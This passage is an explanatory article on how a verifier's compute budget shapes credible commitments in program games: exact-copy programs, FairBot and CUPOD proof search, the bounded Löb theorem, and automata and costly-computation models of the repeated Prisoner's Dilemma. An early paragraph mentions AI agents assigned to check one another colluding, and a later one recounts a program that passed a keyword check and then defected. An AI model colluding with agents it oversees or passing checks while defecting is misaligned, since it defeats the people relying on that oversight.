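# How limits on a verifier's compute shape which AI commitments are credible

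## Commitments, checkers and the cost of checking

In game theory, a commitment is a policy that one party, the committer, fixes in advance and that determines how it will act. A signed contract or a computer program that acts on its owner's behalf can serve as one. Another party, the checker, must decide whether to rely on the commitment, and usually has to inspect something first, such as the wording of the contract, the code of the program or a record of past behaviour. Inspection takes time, and every checker has a budget that limits the running time, proof symbols or queries it can use. A commitment is credible when the checker can obtain, within its budget, adequate grounds for believing that the committer will keep it.

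These ideas have a practical use in AI because an AI system is software, which its owner can show to other people. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies game theory and AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A charity might use an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities, and publish the system's source code. The other charities could then read how it will act, which nobody can do with a human director's brain. But AI agents assigned to check one another could also use what they know about each other to collude, which is partly why Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study this kind of openness in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

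### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the theory uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the story about prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version, they play only once. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

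| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gains a point by defecting either way, so defection dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains a point by breaking the promise, and the other player can work this out.

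### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action. The dominance argument no longer applies, because it holds Column's action fixed while Row switches from C to D. Column's program can respond to the text of Row's program, so a switch by Row may change what Column does.

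Write p₁(p₂) for the action that program p₁ chooses after reading p₂. Player 1's payoff from the pair of programs is then

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the table. A pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if no other program q would give player 1 more against p₂, so that U₁(q, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every q, and the same holds for player 2 against p₁. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term. It means a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

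The simplest cooperative program needs only one instruction, which is to cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR, and later writers call it CliqueBot. Several people found it independently. In an end note, Howard credits R. P. McAfee with the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, and Tennenholtz found it again in 2004.

When both players submit this exact-copy program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the deviating player gets 1 at best (by defecting) and 0 at worst. Since 1 is less than 2, neither player can gain by deviating alone. Reading source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Duclaux and colleagues prove that two programs that always defect are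 still a program equilibrium.

A program can contain its own text, even though adding the text makes the program longer. Howard printed a 37-line BASIC program that does this. It has eighteen lines of instructions, then the same eighteen lines as stored data, then an end marker. The instructions run through the stored data twice, comparing it with the first half of the opponent's program and then with the second half. The check takes about one comparison per line and stops at the first mismatch, so an ordinary computer could check even a million-character program in well under a second.

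Howard also worked out how the program would fare in a population. Suppose five copies of it and five programs that always defect play each other once. Each copy scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector scores 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

Exact-copy programs can fail to cooperate when people write them separately. Suppose Column submits the exact-copy program but adds a comment, a line of explanation that a computer skips when it runs the code. Row's program compares the two texts, finds a mismatch and defects. Column's program does the same. Each player gets 1, though both wanted cooperation and used the same method to get it. Howard saw that a few extra spaces would have the same effect. If two of his five exact-copy programs had such spaces, those two would score 10 points each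 and the other three 11, and if all five differed they would do no better than the defectors. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

Some repairs are easy but limited. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ everywhere else. An author could also give the program a list of acceptable partners, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that someone outside the program must then do all the reasoning about who belongs on the list. A more ambitious repair would compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. But no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program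 equilibrium*. This repair would not clearly help here anyway. As Filan observed, near-copies of the exact-copy program do behave differently, since each cooperates with a different text.

### What a check can cost

To cooperate with programs other than copies of itself, a checker has to establish how they will behave. This can require compute for four tasks: finding a proof, checking a proof that someone else supplies, running the other program, and reading enough to know what a proof is about.

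Finding an answer can take much more work than checking it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,023. If they try the prime numbers in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, they fail nineteen times before reaching 71, which divides 8,023 and leaves 113. Someone who is given the answer "71 times 113" can confirm it with one multiplication. Every two digits added to the number make the list of candidates roughly ten times longer but the multiplication only slightly longer.

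Proofs about programs can also be much harder to find than to check. Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the proof line by line. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that checking takes time proportional to the proof's length. The programs in their paper find proofs by checking every string of characters up to a maximum length k, in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of thirty characters, there are about 590 trillion strings of length ten, and useful proofs are far longer. A committer can spare the checker this search by finding the proof and handing it over, so that the checker only has to verify it. Cryptographic proofs can reduce the checker's work further, since checking one can take much less time than running the computation it verifies.

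A checker can also run the other program to see what it does, instead of relying on a proof. Duclaux and colleagues treat a completed run as a kind of proof, because it shows step by step how the program reaches its action. But checking this way takes the other program's full running time, and it shows only what the program does in the one case tested. If each program begins by running the other, each run starts another run inside it and neither program ever finishes. Howard noticed this regress and concluded that the rules of the game would have to include a time limit.

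Of the work a verifier must do, reading is the easiest to overlook. The proof checker in Critch and colleagues' paper takes the opponent's source code, a proof, and the statement the proof is supposed to establish. Even a valid proof is useless if it concerns a different program from the one the committer will run, or if it shows that the program cooperates with somebody else. The rules of a program game guarantee that each side sees the other's true source code, so reading takes no more compute than the length of the text requires. Outside such games, that guarantee can be missing. For example, the owner of an AI model may let others question the model but keep its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, private.

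The exact-copy program uses compute only to read the other program. It relies on its author having worked out beforehand what two copies do when they meet, so it needs no proof but cannot handle a program its author never considered.

### Soundness and the end of the budget

A check is sound if it accepts only true claims, which makes it safe to act on. Cryptographers usually accept a slightly weaker standard that lets a false claim pass with negligible probability. FairBot(k) is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. To cooperate with an opponent that defects, it would have to find a valid proof of a false statement, and a sound proof system contains none. FairBot(k) is therefore what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. The argument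 assumes that the proof system is sound. Their paper uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which few mathematicians doubt.

Passing a check that takes little compute is often no evidence of cooperation. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, which took almost no compute, and cooperated if they found them. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

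A check can be sound however few true claims it accepts, so a check that rejected everything would be sound. Any checker with a limited budget will fail to confirm some true claims. In the factoring puzzle, a solver who gives up after testing the first ten primes has shown that 8,023 has no prime factor up to 29. This doesn't prove that 8,023 is prime, and it is in fact composite. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about searches for proofs, where failing to find a proof of a claim is different from proving the claim false.

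A checker that reaches no verdict still has to act, so it needs a default. It can refuse, like FairBot(k), which defects when its search finds no proof. Or it can trust, like CUPOD(k), the mirror-image program of Critch and colleagues, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. In their example, CUPOD(k) plays against a program that always defects, and changing only the budget changes the outcome. When k is 10, no proof of the opponent's defection is short enough, so CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0 while the defector gets 3. When k is a billion, roughly 200,000 pages of text, the proof fits easily, so CUPOD(k) finds it and defects, and both players get 1.

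Which default is better depends on the opponents the checker expects to meet. Suppose that with probability p the opponent will do whatever the checker does, and that otherwise it will defect. Trusting then earns 2p on average and refusing earns 1, so trusting is better when p is above one half. But this calculation treats p as fixed, and in a program game the opponent's author can read the default before writing anything. Trusting on timeout rewards anyone who writes a program that defects and is too tangled to analyse within k symbols. Refusing has the opposite effect. Critch and colleagues argue that because FairBot(k) gives no reward to an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even one that would have cooperated, authors have a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Both defaults have drawbacks, but for a checker that will face many strangers, refusing has the better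 effect on what those strangers write.

### Limits on the checker and on the committer

A limit on the checker restricts what it can establish about a commitment, while a limit on the committer restricts which policies it can adopt or how much computing it can do to carry them out. The two are easy to confuse in a program game, because each program is both its owner's commitment and a check on the other side. Filan described a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold in which entrants had to write very short JavaScript programs that risked disqualification if they ran for too long. Those rules limited both how complicated a policy an entrant could commit to and how closely the program could examine its opponent.

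Limits on the committer can make checking easier. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, so a checker never faces one that runs for ever. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, offers an alternative, which is to leave programs unrestricted and assign a default action, such as defection, to any that never stops.

Howard gives a case in which the committer benefits from being slow. A fast program always has time to compute what a slow program will do against it, and then plays the same action. The slow program's owner gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better. The fast program can rely on that cooperation because it has computed the slow program's action in full. If the slow program took too long to simulate, the fast program could no longer check that it would cooperate, even if it still did. Howard also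 considers a game that requires programs only to stop eventually. A program in this game could simulate N steps of its opponent and defect if the opponent had not finished by then. Some N is large enough for any given opponent, but no single N works for all of them.

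## Games in which memory is limited or computing time costs payoff

Limits on the committer can make cooperation stable even when neither player can read the other's program. The oldest such results, from the 1980s, concern a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players repeat for a number of rounds known to both. Each player sees only the other's past moves. The threat of punishment in later rounds sustains cooperation, as reading source code does in a program game.

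### Backward induction

Suppose there are 100 rounds with Howard's payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives 1. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect, as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will change round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, leaves constant defection as the only equilibrium outcome, and each player ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would get by always cooperating.

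People in experiments often cooperate for the whole game. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, remark that it is hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than players who always defect. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that does well in computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all 100 rounds. A player who defects against tit-for-tat before the last round gains one point at once and loses at least one in the next round, when the opponent copies the defection. Only a defection in round 100 increases the player's total, which rises from 200 to 201. To gain that point, the player has to know when round 100 has arrived.

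### Players too small to count the rounds

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. A machine that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and then defects needs 100 states. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all 100 rounds, so its moves can't be used to tell the rounds apart, and the machine has to enter a new state in each one. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cooperative states forever and never defect.

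If the rules of an n-round game require both players to use automata with at least 2 and fewer than n states, two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this simple version of the result. Abraham Neyman, a game theorist at the Hebrew University, had proved a more surprising version in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), which allows machines with far more states than the game has rounds. His survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact statement. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automaton sizes lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, then some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. In this equilibrium, the players choose their automata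 at random, with fixed probabilities. With k = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the permitted sizes run from 10 states to 10^16, and each player would average at least 1.75 per round, provided that 10,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

Machines with 10^16 states could easily count to 10,000 if they had nothing else to remember. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis (1994) therefore built an equilibrium that fills their memory. According to the University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity*, each player uses its moves in the first d rounds to spell out a string of length d, called a "business card". The next d rounds even out any difference in score that the exchange produced. From then on, the players alternate between cooperating for a while and playing back the two cards combined. If either player makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game.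 The players choose their cards at random, so neither can build the other's card into its machine in advance. Storing the card uses up the states that a machine could have used to count rounds.

This works for every automaton size that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, but fails at exponential size. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium of an n-round game if both automata have at least 2^(n−1) states. That is the number of different sequences of moves an opponent could have made before the last round, or about 6 × 10^29 for a 100-round game.

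| States allowed to each player in an n-round game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only constant defection, since a one-state machine always makes the same move |
| 2 to n − 1 | Tit-for-tat against itself, with cooperation in every round |
| Between n^(1/k) and n^k, for large n | Average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation |
| 2^(n−1) or more | Only constant defection |

Neyman later showed, in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, that a limit on one of the two players is enough. The smaller player risks being predicted by a larger machine, though. Neyman's survey addresses this risk with a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ. A machine with m states can repeat a random sequence of m moves. To exploit it, the opponent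 has to identify which of the 2^m possible sequences it is playing. Ben-Porath proved that a larger opponent gains almost nothing in the long run unless its size grows exponentially with m. Once its size grows faster than 2^m, it can win nearly every round.

Finite automata are weak computers because they have no memory apart from their states. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Turing machines. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, if players may use any Turing machine, one machine can easily compute the best reply to another in a game of known length, and can again defect in the last round. Muhammad and Joseph (2026) report in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* that cooperation survives if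 the rules restrict the size of the machines. This restriction limits the length of the program but not the tape. It can still keep a player from identifying the last round, because the program has to encode the number of rounds. A short formula is enough for a number such as 10^100, but most hundred-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits.

These theorems prove that cooperative equilibria exist, but they do little to show that real players would reach them. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation in such models usually comes from "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complicated that following it takes all the machine's power. Halpern and Pass likewise find the strategies too complex to explain why people cooperate. Tit-for-tat is simple enough to avoid this criticism, but the result for it requires players with fewer states than there are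 rounds, and few computers are that small.

### A price on memory

In the machine games of Halpern and Pass, computer scientists at Cornell, each player can choose any Turing machine. A complexity function assigns a number to every combination of machine and input, which can stand for running time, memory or program length. A player's payoff depends on these numbers and on the actions that all the machines take, so using a more complex machine can reduce the player's payoff.

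In their opening example, a single player sees a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing were free, the player should always work out the answer. But for a long enough number, the computation costs more than the extra dollar, so the player should decline.

The same accounting can make tit-for-tat stable in the repeated dilemma. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a payoff in round m counts for 0.95^m of its face value. Two tit-for-tat players each get

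2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^100) ≈ 37.8.

A player who counts the rounds and defects in the last one gains one point, worth 0.95^100, or about 0.006, after discounting. If remembering the round number lowers the payoff by 0.007, this strategy leaves the player about 0.001 worse off. Always defecting needs no memory, but it earns only about 20.8 against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best reply to itself.

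In general, the payoff penalty for using memory has to be at least g × δ^N, where g is the gain from defecting in one round, δ is the discount factor and N is the number of rounds. This threshold falls quickly as the game gets longer, and at 200 rounds it is about 0.000035. An earlier paper, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), could therefore conclude that any positive penalty is enough if the game is long enough. That conclusion depends on discounting, because without it the gain from defecting in the last round stays at one full point however long the game lasts.

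*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a game in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Both players cooperate for 99 rounds, and in round 100 the defector gets 3 and the tit-for-tat player gets 0. The tit-for-tat player knows that the defection is coming and could gain a point in each of the last two rounds by defecting in both. With the numbers above, those two points are worth about 0.012, so the payoff lost by using memory would have to be roughly twice as large here to outweigh them.

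All this assumes that tit-for-tat uses no memory. Halpern and Pass's machines receive the opponent's moves as input, so tit-for-tat can respond to the latest one without storing anything. A finite automaton needs a second state to respond. Muhammad and Joseph study an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's payoff is the average per round minus λ for each state. Grim trigger is a machine that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. When two such machines play each other, neither enters its punishment state, so either player can gain λ by switching to a one-state machine that always cooperates. The switch removes the threat that deterred the other player from defecting. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, since two copies playing each other never use the state that defects.

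Cooperation can survive this charge if the players defect at the start. Suppose, with Howard's payoffs, that each player uses a three-state machine that defects twice and then cooperates, restarting whenever the opponent departs from this pattern. Two copies cooperate from the third round on, and each averages 2 − 3λ. A machine that always defects has only one state, so its charge is λ. Against the three-state machine, it repeatedly meets two defections and one cooperation, so it averages (1 + 1 + 3)/3 − λ, or 5/3 − λ. The three-state machine does at least as well when λ is at most 1/6. Muhammad and Joseph's general formula gives the same limit, and above it no equilibrium with these payoffs leads to lasting mutual cooperation.

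When using memory reduces a player's payoff, cooperation can therefore become easier or harder to sustain, depending on whether players give up the ability to count rounds or the ability to punish. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a suitable choice of payoff deductions can make almost any strategy look optimal. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect, because changing takes effort. This is a reasonable account of human behaviour, but predicting whether two particular programs will cooperate requires knowing the deductions they actually face.

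Payoff penalties for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If choosing at random lowers a player's payoff more than making a fixed choice does, each player would rather switch to whichever fixed move does best against the other, so no pair of strategies is stable. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising adds no penalty.

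### Discounting payoffs by computing time

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, brought a cost of computing into program games. Players may submit any program, including one that never stops. A player whose program takes t steps gets

δ^t × u,

where u is the payoff from the table and δ is a number slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10^−12 for current technology. At that rate, a million steps cost a player one millionth of the payoff, while a trillion steps cost about 63 per cent of it. A program that never stops earns nothing. If only one program stops, its owner gets the best payoff that its action could have earned, discounted for its own running time. The game therefore needs no time limit of the kind Howard thought necessary.

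With this rule, Fortnow proved a folk theorem, which is a result about the range of payoffs that equilibria can produce. The theorem uses a player's pure minimax, the lowest payoff that the opponent can force on the player by committing to one fixed action when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The theorem covers any finite two-player game with no negative payoffs in which each player can get more than this minimum. For any way of choosing the two actions jointly at random that gives each player at least its minimum on average, and for every ε > 0, there is a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives both players payoffs within ε of those averages. With Howard's payoffs, this includes mutual cooperation and also lopsided arrangements, such as one in which Column always cooperates and Row defects half the time,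 which gives Row an average of 2.5 and Column an average of 1.

The proof extends the exact-copy program. Each player writes a random string into an otherwise fixed program. If the two programs match apart from their strings, each combines the strings bit by bit and uses the result to look up a pair of actions in a shared table. The combined string is random as long as either player's string is, so neither player can bias the result alone. If the programs don't match, the fixed program runs the other one, waits for its action, and then plays whatever leaves the other player worst off. If the deviating program never stops, its owner earns zero anyway.

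Checking reduces a player's payoff here, so each player would like to skip it. But if a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma saved time by submitting a program that cooperates immediately without reading anything, the other program would detect the different text and defect. Grim trigger lacks this protection, because the opponent sees only moves and a player can remove the punishment state unnoticed. Mutual cooperation after t steps yields 2δ^t, while a deviator gets at most 1, so with Fortnow's δ the check can take up to about 690 billion steps before deviating becomes worthwhile.

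A player who gains nothing by checking another player's code has no reason to give up even a little payoff to do it. In Fortnow's example, player 1 can always get 1 by playing an action called U, and can never get more. Without discounting, a joint plan can give player 1 an average of 1 and player 2 an average of 3. With discounting, player 1 does slightly better by playing U at once than by running a program that reads player 2's code. Player 2 would then respond to U with the action that gives player 2 a payoff of 5, so the joint plan fails. The theorem excludes such games by requiring that each player could get more than the minimum.

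Discounting can also model games in which the difficulty of a computation matters. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) describes a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he can factor it. Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins, but in practice Alice can choose a number too hard to factor. When payoffs shrink with computing time, how well Alice does depends on how hard factoring is.

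### Whether the other side can rely on the limit

A player's claim that it cannot count to 100 gives the other player little reassurance if its memory cannot be inspected, because a counter that reaches 100 needs only seven bits. If the other player suspects a hidden counter, it expects a defection in the last round and has a reason to defect one round earlier. The theories mostly avoid this problem by assumption. The permitted automaton sizes are part of the rules, and Halpern and Pass assume that everyone knows how much using each machine reduces a player's payoff. They note that their model can include uncertainty about this, but modeling the other player's doubt does not remove it.

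The business cards offer a partial answer, because a player who recites both cards correctly shows that it has stored them. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, describe this step as players proving to each other what they have memorised. But a correct recitation proves only that the player has at least that much memory. A larger automaton could recite the cards and also count the rounds, and Yue and Mengrui call the result "fragile" because larger automata can earn more. The results with one limited player are more useful, since they hold even if the other player has unlimited memory. The limited player may lose the last round, but most of the cooperation survives as long as its limit is common knowledge.

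A limit is harder to defend if someone can lift it later. Muhammad and Joseph consider a related case in which players can replace their machines during the game. Once two of the three-state machines have begun to cooperate, neither needs its opening states again, so each player would switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates. The other player could then defect without punishment. The paper proves that lasting mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium under these conditions if each state reduces a player's payoff by any amount.

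Halpern and Pass's framework suggests remedying this by charging players for changing strategy. A single charge of 0.01 would outweigh the 0.006 that a tit-for-tat player could gain by adding a counter. But it would not stop players with three-state machines from dropping two states, because doing so saves 2λ in every later round, and in an endless game those savings eventually exceed any single charge.

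Fortnow's game avoids much of the difficulty because the players submit their programs once and each program reads the other's code. Neither player can see how much the other values time, but a player too impatient to spend time on the check would have to submit a program without it, and the opponent's program would detect the omission by reading the code.

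## Programs that cooperate when they find a short proof

Fortnow's programs cooperate only with opponents whose text matches theirs apart from a random string, so adding a comment to one program would still make both players defect. FairBot(k) avoids this problem by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which can succeed whatever the opponent's text looks like. CUPOD(k), which cooperates by default, searches in the same way for a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues wrote both as short Python functions, outlined below.

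```
FairBot(k), after reading the opponent's source code:
    for each string of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if the string is a valid proof that the opponent
        cooperates with FairBot(k):
            cooperate and stop
    defect

CUPOD(k), after reading the opponent's source code:
    for each string of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if the string is a valid proof that the opponent
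        defects against CUPOD(k):
            defect and stop
    cooperate
```

CUPOD stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection". FairBot(k) also goes by the name DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The budget matters even against the simplest opponents. The earlier example matched CUPOD(k) against a defector, and the table adds FairBot(k) and an opponent that always cooperates. The first number in each cell is the payoff to FairBot or CUPOD.

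| | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot(10)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot(10^9)** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CUPOD(10)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **CUPOD(10^9)** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

With a budget of ten symbols, FairBot finds no proof and defects against a program that would have cooperated with it. A budget of a billion symbols corrects this mistake, as well as CUPOD's. But the larger budget also leads FairBot to cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, which earns it one point less than defecting would. A related program called PrudentBot would defect in that case.

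### Two copies of FairBot(k)

Each copy of FairBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch (2016) proved that two copies cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks. After around five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

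Most people who predict defection reason that proving the second copy cooperates seems to require a proof that it finds a proof about the first copy, which requires a proof about the second copy's search, and so on without end. No proof of k symbols could contain such an endless chain. Some try to work up from smaller budgets, but this fails because FairBot(k) searches only for proofs about FairBot(k), not about a copy with a smaller budget. Others notice that both outcomes fit the definition. If a short enough proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, and if none exists, both defect. The programs are deterministic and always stop, so only one of these can happen, but the definition alone doesn't show which.

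A proof only has to establish that the opponent's search succeeds, and the search is certain to succeed if a short enough proof exists among the strings it checks. The regress argument rests on the false premise that the proof must trace this search step by step. Critch adapted a result from the 1950s to show that a short enough proof exists.

### Löb's theorem

Fix a proof system, such as Peano arithmetic, and write □P for the statement that P has a proof in that system. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is the following:

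If the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

A sound system proves only true statements, so □P → P is true for every P. By Löb's theorem, however, the system can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Critch and colleagues recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that such a cure is bound to work.

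For two copies of FairBot, let p be the statement that both cooperate. If their searches had no limit, any proof of p would lead both copies to cooperate. The proof system can establish this from their code, so it proves □p → p and, by Löb's theorem, p itself. But a program with no limit on its search would run for ever against an opponent that defects, so earlier results about such programs described idealised players that no computer could run. Extending the argument to programs that have to stop requires a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the length of proofs, measured in symbols.

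### The bounded theorem and its proof

The notation □ₙP means that P has a proof of at most n symbols. The bounded Löb theorem concerns a family of statements p[k], one for each budget k, and uses two functions. The first, f(k), is a limit on proof length, and p[k] is true if it has a proof within that limit. The second, the proof-expansion function e(n), is the number of symbols the system needs to prove that a given text of n symbols is a valid proof.

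Suppose that the system proves, for every k above some number,

□ₙ p[k] → p[k], where n = f(k).

Suppose also that for every constant C, f(k) exceeds e(C × log₂ k) once k is large enough. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

The logarithm appears because the proofs must contain k, and writing k takes about log₂ k binary digits, or 30 when k is a billion. For FairBot(k), p[k] is the statement that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate, and f(k) is k. Critch's proof runs as follows, with p short for p[k].

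1. Choose a smaller budget m, which depends on k. It has to grow faster than log₂ k, but slowly enough that e(m) stays well below k. Then construct a self-referring sentence ψ for which the system proves ψ ↔ (□ₘψ → p). In words, ψ amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most m symbols, both copies cooperate". A standard technique called the diagonal lemma produces such sentences. One proof of fixed length establishes the equivalence for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds a multiple of log₂ k symbols.

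2. Suppose that ψ has a proof of at most m symbols. Adding the equivalence from step 1 turns it into a proof of □ₘψ → p. This step distributes provability over implication: a proof of "X implies Y" and a proof of X together make a proof of Y, and their lengths add up. The new proof has m symbols plus a multiple of log₂ k.

3. On the same supposition, the system can also prove □ₘψ, by verifying the proof of ψ line by line. This is bounded inner necessitation, and it takes e(m) symbols.

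4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p. It has m + e(m) symbols plus a multiple of log₂ k, which is less than k when k is large. Therefore □ₘψ → □ₖp.

5. If p has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find one and cooperate, so □ₖp → p. Combined with step 4, this gives □ₘψ → p. The system can carry out this whole argument for every large k at once. Since □ₘψ → p is equivalent to ψ, the system has now proved ψ.

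6. That proof of ψ is a single text of fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log₂ k symbols. For large k it therefore fits within m symbols. So □ₘψ is true, the system can prove it, and step 5 gives p.

The finished proof of p also has a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log₂ k. For large k this total is far less than k, so both searches find a proof and both copies cooperate. The argument doesn't require tracing the steps of either search, so no regress arises.

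The third step takes the most symbols. Suppose k is a billion and m is (log₂ k)², or about 900. If verifying a proof takes ten times as many symbols as the proof itself, the proof of p in step 4 has about 10,000 symbols plus some overhead, which is far below k. But if verifying a proof of n symbols took 2ⁿ symbols, the condition would fail, because a proof of C × log₂ k symbols would take k^C symbols to verify, which is at least k when C is 1 or more. The theorem therefore applies to two copies of FairBot(k) only if the system can verify its own proofs in a moderate number of symbols.

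### How much inner necessitation costs

Critch and colleagues assumed that this cost is linear, so that e(n) is a fixed multiple of n. They considered this typical of real proof systems, where a program can check a proof in time proportional to its length. But inner necessitation requires the system to express the check as a proof in its own language, which for Peano arithmetic means a proof about whole numbers that encode formulas.

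In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound that had been assumed. They used one proof system, Peano arithmetic with two added constants for the actions, and showed that verifying a proof within the system takes a second proof whose length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. Proving this bound alone took 96,000 lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It now follows, without assuming the bound, that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself, because k eventually outgrows every fixed power of log₂ k.

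However, the budget k exceeds the sixteenth power only when k is very large. With all constants set to 1 and k equal to a billion, (log₂ k)^16 is about 4 × 10^23, far more than the budget. Apart from trivially small values of k, it falls below k only from about k = 2^109, or 6.5 × 10^32. This estimate takes m to be log₂ k, but step 1 requires m to grow faster than that. If m is (log₂ k)², k must reach 2^256.

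These figures measure how loose the proved bound is, not the budget at which two copies of FairBot(k) begin to cooperate. Verification may take far less compute than the bound allows, and the constants omitted from the calculation could be large. The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Critch and colleagues ask readers what two proof-searching programs will do with a budget of 10^12, but their proof does not establish whether that budget is large enough. They list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem.

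### CUPOD(k) against itself, and programs that differ

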